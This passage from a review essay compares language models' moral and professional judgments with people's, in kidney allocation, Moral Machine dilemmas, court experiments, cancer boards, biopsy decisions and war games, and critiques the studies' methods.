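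Twenty interviews can show that people reason in these ways, but not how common each way is. The explanations are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they made on other grounds.

### Hard choices and missing data

More data would help if people had settled values that their answers only partly reveal. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) takes this view and proposes sampling people's preferences about kidney allocation repeatedly over time, so that the results reflect deeply held views rather than fleeting judgments. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that for some choices the relevant data don't exist. He assumes an ideal AI system that draws correct conclusions from its data, so a better algorithm would not solve the problem.

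Some decisions are what philosophers call hard choices. Villiger describes someone deciding whether to become a physician, which represents helping others, or a philosopher, which represents the pursuit of truth. The person finds neither career better overall, but she wouldn't happily toss a coin, as she could if they were equally good. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, Villiger says that the options are on a par. The person can then commit to one, for example by deciding to be someone who takes responsibility for others' well-being. Her commitment gives her a new reason, which no earlier record could have contained.

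Her later behavior won't reveal what happened either. If she commits to medicine, she will act as if she had always preferred it. If she drifts into one option without committing, she may choose differently next time, as if she were indifferent. Villiger concludes that a system trained on behavior will tend to mistake hard choices for easy ones. He suggests programming it to flag likely hard choices, such as when the options involve different kinds of value and neither is better overall.

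Choices may be hard because of parity, or because people don't know something relevant, in which case the only problem is too little data. The kidney studies give some support to the latter view. If a participant gives her usual answer 86% of the time and each answer is independent, the majority of five answers will match it 98% of the time. For most people, a few repetitions would be enough to identify their usual answer.

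Repeating the question works less well for someone who chooses one patient 55% of the time and the other 45%. The majority of five answers would match her more common choice only 59% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 270 answers. Even then, the researcher would know only that she picks one patient slightly more often, which doesn't show that she values that patient's claim more.

Another experiment could help tell parity from a near tie. Suppose an extra year of expected life always settles her choice between two otherwise identical patients. If the contested pair were tied, adding a year to one patient's prospects should settle that choice too. If she still wavers, her choices don't fit a single scale with a constant amount of random error. This would support parity without proving it, because complicated comparisons may also produce more errors. Even so, behavior can provide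 more evidence about hard choices than Villiger allows, at least before the person commits.

### Choices that change the chooser

Villiger's other case is the transformative choice, an idea he takes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. Someone deciding whether to become a parent can't know what parenthood will be like for her until she experiences it, and the experience may change what she values. Villiger says major medical decisions are often transformative too. People making such choices don't know which option they would value more, so their choices are poor evidence of their values.

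A system could learn from people who have already had an experience, but it would need to translate their values into those of the person deciding whether to have it, and utilities are hard to compare between people. Villiger argues that comparing them would require two points with known positions on both people's scales, and that no such points seem to exist. Ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may understand the words differently. Health economists fix two points by scoring death as 0 and full health as 1, although this assumes that the distance between them matters equally to everyone.

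In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor" for patients who can't decide for themselves. It would combine population data with the patient's own emails, blog posts and social media. Villiger replies that this creates a dilemma, because the patient's writing reflects her values but can't draw on experience of an outcome she has never had, and the experiences of people who have had that outcome reflect their values rather than hers.

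This objection is weaker against a forecast than against a justification. Other people's answers can predict an individual well, as they did in the 2018 choice prediction competition. Researchers could test whether this also holds for transplants by asking patients beforehand how they expect to feel about the transplant and asking a year later how they do feel. They could then check whether reports from similar patients predicted the later answers better than the patients' own forecasts did. If so, data on how patients will value the outcome are scarce but obtainable.

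Villiger's remaining point would hold even if a system passed the test. Suppose the system correctly predicts that a woman who doesn't want children would be glad to have them once she became a parent. Her present values conflict with the values she would have as a parent. More records of people who became parents would make the prediction more precise, but they would not show how much weight to give each set of values.

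## How language models weigh lives and other moral trade-offs

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, an early attempt to give a machine human moral judgment by training a language model on a large number of crowd workers' judgments of everyday situations. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that Delphi substantially outperformed general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and could adjust to subtle changes of context. The main criticism was that crowd workers are a narrow group, and Delphi inherited systematic biases and cultural limitations from its training data. Collecting more judgments from the same crowd would not have fixed this. Delphi's developers recommended combining such models with systems that represent moral theories explicitly.

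More recent studies mostly test general-purpose language models, which learn from text of all kinds. Any moral judgment these models show comes from that text and from later training by their developers, so researchers have to find out whose judgment it resembles, if anyone's.

### Agreement in clear cases, disagreement in hard ones

*Who Gets the Kidney?* directly compares nine language models with people on kidney allocation by giving the models the questions from three earlier studies of human participants. According to Penn State's account of the paper, the participants had no specified medical training, so the comparison is with lay judgment, not that of transplant physicians. The researchers presented the work in June 2026, but the models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and early 2025.

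The first set of questions contained 14 pairs of patients, described by age, drinks per day before diagnosis and number of dependents. Nine pairs differed in only one of these features. When that feature was age or drinking, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They matched most people's choices less reliably when the patients differed in number of dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer dependents, unlike most people.

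The other five pairs required a trade-off, and models could disagree almost completely. One pair set a 32-year-old with two dependents against an 18-year-old with none. GPT-4o picked the 18-year-old in all 60 runs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the 32-year-old in 97% of its runs. Someone who consulted only one of these models would see little sign in its answers that the choice was debatable.

This near-certainty was typical, so the models rarely gave minority answers (0.2% to 6.2%, against 17.3% among people). The detailed results imply that the researchers counted a model's answer as a minority one when it differed from that model's own usual choice. The figures therefore measure how much a model's answers vary, and a model that always disagrees with people can still score low. Llama 3.3 had the lowest figure, with two minority answers out of 840.

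A second set of questions tested how the models rank competing features. The 289 human participants had compared every pair of eight imaginary patients, 28 comparisons in all. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers ranked the patients by the share of comparisons each one won. The top two and bottom two patients were the same for people and every model. Among the middle four, people gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many models did the opposite.

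*Who Gets the Kidney?* describes several models as prioritizing a single feature regardless of the others. Both DeepSeek models ranked all four younger patients above all four older ones. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked all four light drinkers above all four heavy drinkers. Such a ranking is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. People were more flexible and might favor an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

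The win rates suggest that the models relied heavily on one feature but made some exceptions. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had always chosen light drinkers over heavy ones, each light drinker would have won at least four of seven comparisons, or 57%. The lowest-ranked light drinker won only 50%, so the model must sometimes have picked a heavy drinker. Llama 3.3's lowest-ranked light drinker won 51% and DeepSeek-V3's lowest-ranked younger patient won 54%, both also below 57%.

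Their priorities also depended on factors unrelated to the patients. The conversation normally included a model's earlier answers. When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. Shuffling the 14 pairs changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preferred patient in 43% of them, but no such change affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices on those pairs.

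In two of the 14 pairs, several models almost always picked one patient at the default temperature and the other at both a lower and a higher temperature. Temperature alone can't cause this, because it changes how often a model departs from its most probable answer but not which answer that is. Something else probably differed between the runs, such as the earlier answers in the conversation, so near-unanimous answers don't show that a model has a settled preference.

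The researchers also used Boerstler and colleagues' easy and contested pairs of patients. On the easy pairs, where typically more than 90% of people chose the same patient, the models almost always agreed with them. On several contested pairs, most models disagreed with the majority of people. The models gave more weight to extra years of life and to working hours after the transplant, while people cared more about waiting time and obesity. The models also often prioritized a patient's criminal record over dependents or drinking, while people were more willing to make trade-offs between these factors.

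Siding with the minority is a small failure when people are almost evenly divided. In the pair that split Boerstler and colleagues' participants 53 to 47, a model that always picked the less popular patient would score only six points lower than one that always picked the other. Never varying its answer would misrepresent people more than picking the less popular patient would. When the researchers let models express doubt by choosing to flip a coin, most hardly used the option, and rewording it as "I need more information" made little difference.

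### Fine-tuning on 132 people's decisions

A developer could try to correct these mismatches by fine-tuning a model on people's choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* reports such an experiment, which used McElfresh and colleagues' data:

1. The researchers took 40 decisions from each of 132 people. Each person had seen different, randomly generated pairs of patients.
2. They wrote out each pair as text and trained four open language models to produce the person's answer. The training used the first 30 decisions from each person, or 3,960 examples in all.
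3. They tested the models on the last ten decisions from each person, or 1,320 in all.

They did this once with two possible answers and once with a coin flip as a third option. For comparison, they trained a small neural network and a decision tree, neither of them pretrained, on the same decisions. The table shows the share of test decisions that each model predicted correctly. The number after each language model's name is how many billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) it has.

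| Model | Two answers, before | Two answers, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4) | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 (14) | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6% | – | 66.6% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |

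Fine-tuning clearly improved the four language models, which all started only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. After tuning, for example, they chose the lighter drinker about as often as people did. But the decision tree, which was not trained on any text, did as well as the best language model. With 1,320 test decisions, the margin of error is more than two percentage points, so the experiment can't distinguish Qwen's accuracy from that of the tree or the small network.

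Pretraining on text therefore gave no measurable advantage here. The patients differed in only three features, and almost 4,000 decisions were enough to learn how people weigh them. Pretraining on BEAST's predictions likewise stopped helping once there were thousands of gambles to learn from. Pretraining might still help a developer who has only 50 decisions, or whose patients are described by a page of notes instead of three numbers. The experiment tested neither case, since it used only one size of training set and one short format.

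The test was also easy because the training and test decisions came from the same people, and the pairs came from the same random generator. The models had no information about who made each decision, so they couldn't learn anyone's personal values, but they did learn the group's average tendencies. A hospital would need a model to predict other people's decisions and to handle patients with features absent from the training data. Testing on participants whose answers weren't used in training would be a small step in that direction, and testing on physicians would be a larger one.

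In a further experiment, the researchers fitted a separate small neural network to 20 decisions by each of the 132 people and tested it on the person's other 20. It was right 82.4% of the time. Although the two experiments used slightly different test decisions, 20 of a person's own choices seem to have predicted her decisions better than 3,960 choices by everyone. The average person's choice was a better guide in the 2018 choice prediction competition, but there everyone answered the same problems, whereas here each person saw different pairs.

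Language models did not benefit in the same way from seeing a person's choices in a prompt. The researchers showed eight models the same 20 decisions and asked them to answer as that person would. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 58.5% to 64.2%, while GPT-4o fell from 60.5% to 57.2%. The small networks' success shows that the decisions contained enough information for much better predictions.

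Before fine-tuning, none of the four models had ever chosen to flip a coin. Afterward they often did, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient. The models also failed to flip in more than 75% of the decisions where the person had flipped. If people flip in about 30% of decisions, as they did in McElfresh and colleagues' smaller study, then about 70% of randomly placed coin flips would fall in decisions where the person had picked a patient. The tuned models may therefore have learned roughly how often people are undecided, but little about which decisions leave them undecided.

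Part of this error was unavoidable because some of the 132 people never flipped a coin, and a model without data on who is answering can't distinguish them from people who flip often. A fairer test would compare the model's probability of a coin flip with the share of people who flip on the same pair, which would require many people to judge each pair.

### When blame is the only difference

Newer models sometimes choose at random far more often than people do. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, including three released in April 2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4). They ran seven of the 12 both with and without a reasoning step, for a total of 19 versions. The three researchers were also among the four who ran the earlier kidney study.

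The scenario came from Chan and colleagues' earlier study of human participants. Two patients need the same kidney and are identical except that Patient B used to drink heavily, smoke or take drugs, which may have contributed to his kidney failure. He has stopped, and his doctor expects him to do as well as Patient A after the transplant. Participants could give the kidney to either patient or decide at random.

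When deciding who should get a kidney, people chose Patient A 67.6% of the time and Patient B 3.2% of the time, and otherwise left the choice to chance. The models left it to chance in 82.6% of their answers. Models with a reasoning step chose Patient A 9.4% of the time, compared with 24.7% for those without one. If each patient wins half of the random decisions, Patient A would get the kidney about 82% of the time if people decided, and 50% of the time if a model always randomized.

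People and models gave almost the same average rating to the patient's responsibility for the behavior (4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale). Both also held a patient less responsible for missing out on the kidney if he had stopped the behavior. Models with a reasoning step matched people's ratings of responsibility for the disease as well. But models thought it more unfair than people did to decide on the basis of the behavior, with an average rating of 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people.

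These results seem to contradict *Who Gets the Kidney?*, in which models hardly ever flipped a coin. Hosseini and colleagues found that the wording of the option didn't matter. They attribute the contrast to the scenario, in which the patients are otherwise identical and the behavior doesn't affect their medical prospects. That is plausible, but the models are also newer, and only Llama 3.3 appears in both studies. Testing the new models on the old questions would show how much of the contrast is due to the scenario.

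The scenario also helps explain why the two studies differ on drinking. Models in the earlier study consistently favored lighter drinkers, and some put drinking ahead of age, but models in the later study mostly gave drinking no weight. The earlier questions didn't specify whether a heavy drinker would do worse after a transplant, so a model could treat drinking as a sign of a worse outcome. The later questions ruled this out, which left blame as the only reason to count drinking against a patient. Interviewees in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* gave both reasons. Most of Chan and colleagues' participants evidently thought blame was enough, whereas most of the models' answers fit the view that only a patient's prospects count.

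A comparison with other treatments weakly supports this explanation. Hosseini and colleagues also asked the models about a hip replacement, where smoking doesn't cause the condition but makes infection after surgery more likely. The models chose the nonsmoker 23% of the time, compared with 16% for kidneys and 12% for a lung cancer treatment. A few models accounted for most of this difference, which was not statistically significant.

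Models also responded much more than people did to what Patient B had known. People's ratings barely changed when he had no way of learning that his habit could damage his kidneys, but the models' ratings of his responsibility and fault dropped sharply. In that case, models without a reasoning step chose Patient A only 12.6% of the time, compared with 37.4% when Patient B had known the risk. Being misinformed had about the same effect as having no access to the facts, whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI system.

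Reasoning did not bring the models' decisions closer to people's. In five of the seven model families that could run with or without reasoning, it raised responsibility ratings, but it also made random allocation somewhat more common. The reasoning text usually included a statement that the patient was responsible, followed by an appeal to equal treatment as grounds for setting this aside. Hosseini and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a stable commitment to fairness. This text is limited evidence because a model's stated reasons need not be what determined its answer, but the unfairness ratings are consistent with their interpretation.

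Whether this mismatch is a fault depends on what a hospital wants. Hosseini and colleagues stress that nobody has settled whether a patient's past behavior should count. A hospital with a policy against considering blame might prefer the models' answers to the public's. They warn that a doctor who agrees with a model's assessment of responsibility may wrongly expect its recommendation to follow from that assessment, as her own would.

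### Whether larger models come closer to people

The mismatches in older language models would matter less if models improved as they grew. The largest study of this question, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), tested 75 versions of language models, from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, on dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine. That experiment collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries about whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone.

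The scenarios vary nine factors, including the characters' age, sex and number, whether they are people or pets, and whether they are crossing legally. Takemoto calculated each factor's average effect on the model's choices. For example, if characters had a 70% chance of being spared when young and a 40% chance when old, the effect of age would be 0.3. The distance between a model and people is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences between their effects.

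This distance shrank as models grew, roughly in proportion to

S^(−0.10),

where S is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger was therefore about 21% closer to people (10^(−0.10) = 0.79), and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Size explained half of the variation between models on this scale. Models with extended reasoning were closer to people than others of the same size, especially among small models. The release date made no difference once size was taken into account, but 95% of the models came out within two years, which leaves little room to detect a trend. For commercial models, the sizes are also estimates, because the companies don't publish them.

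Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that at almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from human moral judgments than smaller ones. He asked 21 models to rate how wrong the acts in 116 short scenarios were, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. The scenarios come from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into six categories. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently.

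Several differences between the studies could account for this. Takemoto's range includes very small models, which may often fail to follow the scenarios. A model that answers at random has an effect of zero for every factor, so it will be far from people, who have strong preferences about some of them. As models get better at reading the scenarios, they can move closer to people without learning anything specific about human values. Most of the models Kirgis tested could already understand a one-sentence scenario, so the remaining differences are more likely to reflect their developers' training choices.

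The studies also used different human benchmarks. Takemoto compared models with an average over much of the world, while Kirgis used a single American sample, so a model could move closer to one and further from the other. The tasks also measure different things. A model can reproduce widely shared preferences, such as saving people before pets, and still rate disloyalty much more leniently than Americans do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* similarly found that models agreed with people on easy questions and disagreed on contested ones.

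Takemoto's claim has stronger evidence than Kirgis's, because Takemoto's study covers more models and controls for model family. Kirgis calls his results preliminary and infers the trend mainly from a plot that reduces each model's ratings to two dimensions. Neither trend necessarily holds for other moral questions.

The two studies from 2026 also seem to disagree about reasoning, which brought models closer to people in the Moral Machine but not in Hosseini and colleagues' kidney decisions. One likely cause is that only the kidney study let models leave the outcome to chance, since the car in the Moral Machine must either swerve or stay on course. If Hosseini and colleagues had required a choice between the two patients, the models might have picked Patient A as often as people do, or split evenly. The published results can't show which, but McElfresh and colleagues found that people's answers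 also differ greatly when they can decline to choose.

### Changes of wording that should and shouldn't matter

A model that shares people's values should ignore details that don't bear on a decision and respond to those that do. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether models ignore irrelevant details. They selected 30 short stories and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but irrelevant to the moral question that followed. One unpleasant story described a foul smell, and a pleasant one described a picnic.

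In one test, models chose between two actions, one of which broke a common moral rule. For example, they could help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. When Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, read an unpleasant story first, its probability of following the rule fell by more than 30 percentage points on average, even in clear cases. Much of this drop came from adding any story at all. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by only a little over ten points in the model they affected most.

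The mood of the story mattered more when models judged other people's behavior. Shaw and colleagues took 500 everyday situations from Norm Bank, the collection of crowd judgments behind Delphi. Unpleasant stories made Qwen 3, another small model, more likely to call an action wrong, by over 20 points compared with no story and over 15 compared with a neutral one. The stories averaged 941 characters and the situations 57, so most of the text the model read was irrelevant. The effects were less consistent for longer dilemmas from an online forum.

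GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant change on either Norm Bank or the forum dilemmas. This fits Takemoto's finding that larger models vary less in how closely they match people, and suggests that the large changes occur mainly in small models. Such influences also appear to affect people. In older experiments, lawnmower noise made people less helpful and the smell of cinnamon rolls made them more so, although critics dispute this research. Even if the effects in people are real, a model would match them only if it changed by similar amounts in similar circumstances, which these experiments did not measure.

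Schröder and colleagues tested the other requirement, that a model's answers should change when the meaning does. Dillion and colleagues had reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the model did well because the scenarios resembled text in its training data. They changed a few words, or even a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios so that each described a quite different act. The table gives average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini. Negative numbers mean that an act was rated as wrong.

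| Original act | Reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbor | On an elderly mosquito | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself | Before buying food for one's children | 2.6 → −0.3 | 3.7 → 3.8 |
| Copying a classmate's answers in an exam | Copying notes about the exam | −2.2 → −1.3 | −3.8 → −2.4 |

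In the first three cases, people's judgments changed but the model's did not. Schröder and colleagues argue that this happens because a language model generalizes to similar strings of words rather than similar meanings. They report such discrepancies even for Binz and colleagues' Centaur, and large differences between models on the reworded scenarios. The problem isn't universal, since GPT-4o-mini changed its rating more than people did in the last row.

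Some of the reworded sentences are so strange that ignoring the change might be reasonable. A reader who sees that someone cut off an elder's beard "to shave him" may suspect a misprint. People were also divided, and their ratings of the reworded acts in the table typically varied by about two points or more around the average. Ignoring the change in the debt example is harder to excuse, because the sentence is ordinary and most parents would notice the difference at once. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model by current standards, and the test would need repeating on newer ones.

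In the original ratings, GPT-4o-mini placed nearly every act in the table close to one end of the scale, while people's averages were more moderate. This is another weakness, and even a high correlation can hide it because correlation ignores differences of scale.

A developer with little data can check for irrelevant influences without any human answers, by comparing a model's judgments with and without the extra text. But to test whether a model responds correctly to a change in meaning, she needs people to judge both versions, because only their answers show how much the change should matter. Schröder and colleagues therefore recommend validating a model against human responses for every new application.

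## Professional decisions with few or no precedents

Models are hardest to validate against human responses where mistakes do the most harm. Judges, cancer specialists and military leaders are few and busy, and the gravest decisions they face rarely recur. Researchers who compare models with them usually have to rely on small panels and hypothetical cases.

### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal, slightly modified for the experiment. They varied whether a weak precedent supported or undercut the decision under appeal, and how sympathetic the defendant was, which had no legal bearing on the case.

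Law professors expected the precedent to matter more, but it had no detectable effect, while the share of judges who upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. With only about 15 judges per defendant, an estimate like this has a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. But in a larger experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, Spamann et al. (2021, *Judges in the Lab*) could barely detect an effect of precedent, and estimated that it was smaller than the effect of the defendant's irrelevant characteristics.

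Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the 2016 case to GPT-4o and found the opposite pattern. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy for the defendant did not. They tried various prompts to make it decide more like a judge, but none worked.

GPT-4o did resemble law students. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the case to 91 elite American law students, who also followed the precedent rather than their sympathies. A developer who recruited students because judges are hard to find would have concluded that the model matches legal judgment well.

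GPT-4o may resemble the students because of the texts it learned from. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never the defendant's characteristics, even though these seem to have swayed their decisions. A model that learns law from judicial opinions therefore learns how judges justify decisions, which may differ from how they reach them. In a 2026 lecture summarized in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner calls these justifications the "official story" of law. If he is right, training on more opinions would not make a model decide more like a judge. But developers also train models to treat people impartially, which could also explain the resemblance to the students.

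The precedent was weak, so a judge could reasonably give it little weight, and following it more closely doesn't necessarily mean applying the law better. The experiment also left out much of what surrounds a real appeal. Nobody's freedom depended on the answer, and Posner points out that real courts belong to a hierarchy and respond to political and social pressure.

### A legal question with a definite answer

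In their 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran chose a more routine problem, deciding which state's law governed a fictional car accident. Klerman and Spamann had already given this problem to 61 US federal judges in an experiment. According to a French news report, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, they varied where the accident happened, which party was more sympathetic, and whether the court had to apply Wyoming's strict rule or South Dakota's flexible standard. The rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. The standard applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived.

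According to *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech technology magazine Computertrends, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50% each.

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout came closest to the judges' score, but this isn't evidence that they reason like judges, because a model that guessed between two states' laws would do equally well. The judges' errors in this second experiment did not favor the more sympathetic party either, so the evidence that judges respond to sympathy and models don't comes only from the war crimes appeal.

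Posner and Saran do not conclude that the judges were careless. A flexible standard gives judges some discretion, which they may use to avoid results that seem unjust. This could explain departures from the expected answer in South Dakota but not in Wyoming, and the 52% figure combines both states. Posner also says the judges occasionally got facts or law wrong.

### Law against fairness

Judges often have to weigh what the law requires against what seems fair in a particular case. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied this conflict in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to decide on the basis of justice, while people balanced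 the two.

The models were somewhat less rigid when they were asked to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own. As with gambles, a model seems to have some information about human judgment that it doesn't use in its own choices. But even the predictions were far more rigid than people's decisions.

Legal advice can also differ greatly between models that agree on the facts. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked models whether to break a contract. Every model correctly calculated that breaking it would pay above about $2,001. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. Since the arithmetic was the same, the paper suggests that the models may have different normative guardrails. In the opening section's terms, the models shared beliefs about the payoffs but seemed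 to differ in values.

### Cancer boards and stronger treatment

Many hospitals bring cancer cases to a tumor board, a meeting at which surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on a recommendation. Liu, Wang and He (2026), in *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, reviewed comparisons between these boards and AI systems and reported that the AI systems agreed with the boards on 62% to 76% of cases.

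The review is a weak basis for any precise figure. Liu and colleagues say they excluded articles without original data, but several of the 29 studies they included are reviews. The highest figure in their range also looks doubtful. It comes from a study of 100 patients for which they report 76.4% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.764. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can equal the raw agreement rate here only if the board and the model would never agree by chance.

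In one of the better-documented studies, Birsin and colleagues compared ChatGPT-5's choices with a board's decisions for 179 patients with stage II colon cancer. The options were observation, chemotherapy with one kind of drug, or a stronger combination that included oxaliplatin. The model and the board chose the same option for 126 patients (70.4%), and they agreed on whether to give any chemotherapy for 163 (91.1%). They therefore disagreed about whether to give chemotherapy to 16 patients, and about which chemotherapy to give another 37.

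Part of the rise in agreement came from reducing the options from three to two. Based on the published kappas, chance alone would produce about 35% agreement with three options and 68% with two. Kappa, which corrects for chance, still rose from 0.54 to 0.72, so the model was closer to the board on whether to treat than on how strongly to treat.

Most disagreements arose because the model recommended more treatment. Pergialiotis and colleagues found the same tendency in a study of gynecologic cancers, while the human board more often took quality of life into account. The models may have given more weight to controlling the cancer and less to side effects, which would be a difference in values. They may also have had less information. Liu and colleagues note that boards sometimes overruled guideline treatment because of a patient's other illnesses, earlier side effects or wishes, none of which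 the researchers had given to the AI.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the model everything the board knew. Disagreements caused by missing information should then become less common, leaving those caused by different values. In the colon cancer study, agreement was lower for patients aged 70 or over and for those in poorer general health. Both explanations predict this, because such patients are more likely to have other illnesses and may lose more from harsh treatment.

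### Kidney specialists who disagree

A kidney biopsy can show which disease a patient has, but it carries a small risk of serious bleeding. For *Large Language Models’ Clinical Decision-Making on When to Perform a Kidney Biopsy*, Toal, Hill and colleagues (2025) asked 1,181 clinicians in 83 countries 11 questions about when to perform a biopsy, then gave the same questions to eight language models. Seven questions described patients, and the other four were about safety limits, such as the highest blood pressure at which a biopsy would be acceptable. The researchers tested the models before publishing the clinicians' answers, so the models could not have memorized them.

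GPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5 gave the clinicians' most common answer to six of the 11 questions, and the other models did so for between zero and five. Toal and colleagues describe the models' ability to replicate clinicians' decisions as modest. But only 31.6% to 66.5% of clinicians gave the most common answer, depending on the question. These shares add up to about 5.6, which is the number of questions on which the average clinician gave the most common answer. The two best models therefore matched the most common answer about as often as a typical specialist did, although GPT-4 gave two answers to the question in two of its six matches.

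The researchers also scored each set of answers from 0 to 44, with higher scores indicating greater willingness to perform a biopsy. The clinicians' most common answers add up to 23. MedLM, a medical model from Google, scored 11, which put it among the lowest 1% of clinicians, while Claude 3 scored 34, higher than 99% of them. Microsoft Copilot scored exactly 23 but matched only two of the most common answers. It was less willing than most clinicians to recommend a biopsy in some cases and more willing in others, such as for a patient with shrunken kidneys, and the differences canceled out. An AI system can therefore match humans on an overall measure of risk attitude while making different individual decisions.

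Toal and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of risk aversion, but forgoing a biopsy is also risky. A doctor who rarely orders biopsies avoids causing bleeding but may leave a treatable disease undiagnosed. The score measures willingness to risk bleeding and provides little information about how a doctor weighs the risk of a missed diagnosis.

The questions contained only a few test results and nothing about the patient's age or wishes. The researchers also removed the words "in your opinion" from the questions they gave the models, which may have made a request for judgment look like a request for a fact. They tested the models between March and June 2024, so the results are of little use for judging current models.

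### Speaking for patients who cannot

When a patient is unconscious, doctors may have to decide whether to resuscitate her without knowing whether she would want it. The usual aim is to do what she would have chosen, so the right standard is her own preference rather than a guideline or the judgment of a panel of specialists. Doctors generally ask a relative what she would want. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) combined 16 studies and found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' preferences only 68% of the time.

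In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people. The personalized version by Earp and colleagues, described earlier, would add the patient's own writing.

A predictor may easily beat 68% accuracy without being useful. Suppose 75% of patients in some group want resuscitation. Resuscitating everyone would be right 75% of the time, but it would override the wishes of every patient who would refuse. Relatives who are right two-thirds of the time, both for patients who want resuscitation and for those who don't, would be less accurate overall but would protect most of those who would refuse. Researchers comparing a predictor with relatives should therefore report unwanted resuscitations and unwanted deaths separately. Balancing the two errors requires a value judgment, because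 most people would not regard them as equally bad.

The data also have a gap like the one in bail records. Patients who have lost the ability to decide can't confirm a prediction, so researchers usually ask people who can still answer to imagine an illness and say what they would want. An accurate predictor still might not be what a patient wants, because some people would rather have a daughter or husband decide for them, even when they expect that person to make mistakes.

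### Crises that nobody has lived through

Only one country has used nuclear weapons in war, against an enemy that had none. There is no record of leaders making decisions during a nuclear exchange, so researchers who want to compare people with models have to use war games.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had more than a hundred national-security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and ran language models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation through the same scenario. The experts and models broadly agreed on their approach but differed significantly in the specific actions they chose. The results also depended on the model and on whether it decided for the team directly or first wrote a discussion between the players.

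These simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' decisions, so the researchers could not create a varied group of players by changing the descriptions. The experts played in teams, so the study recorded far fewer independent human decisions than it had participants.

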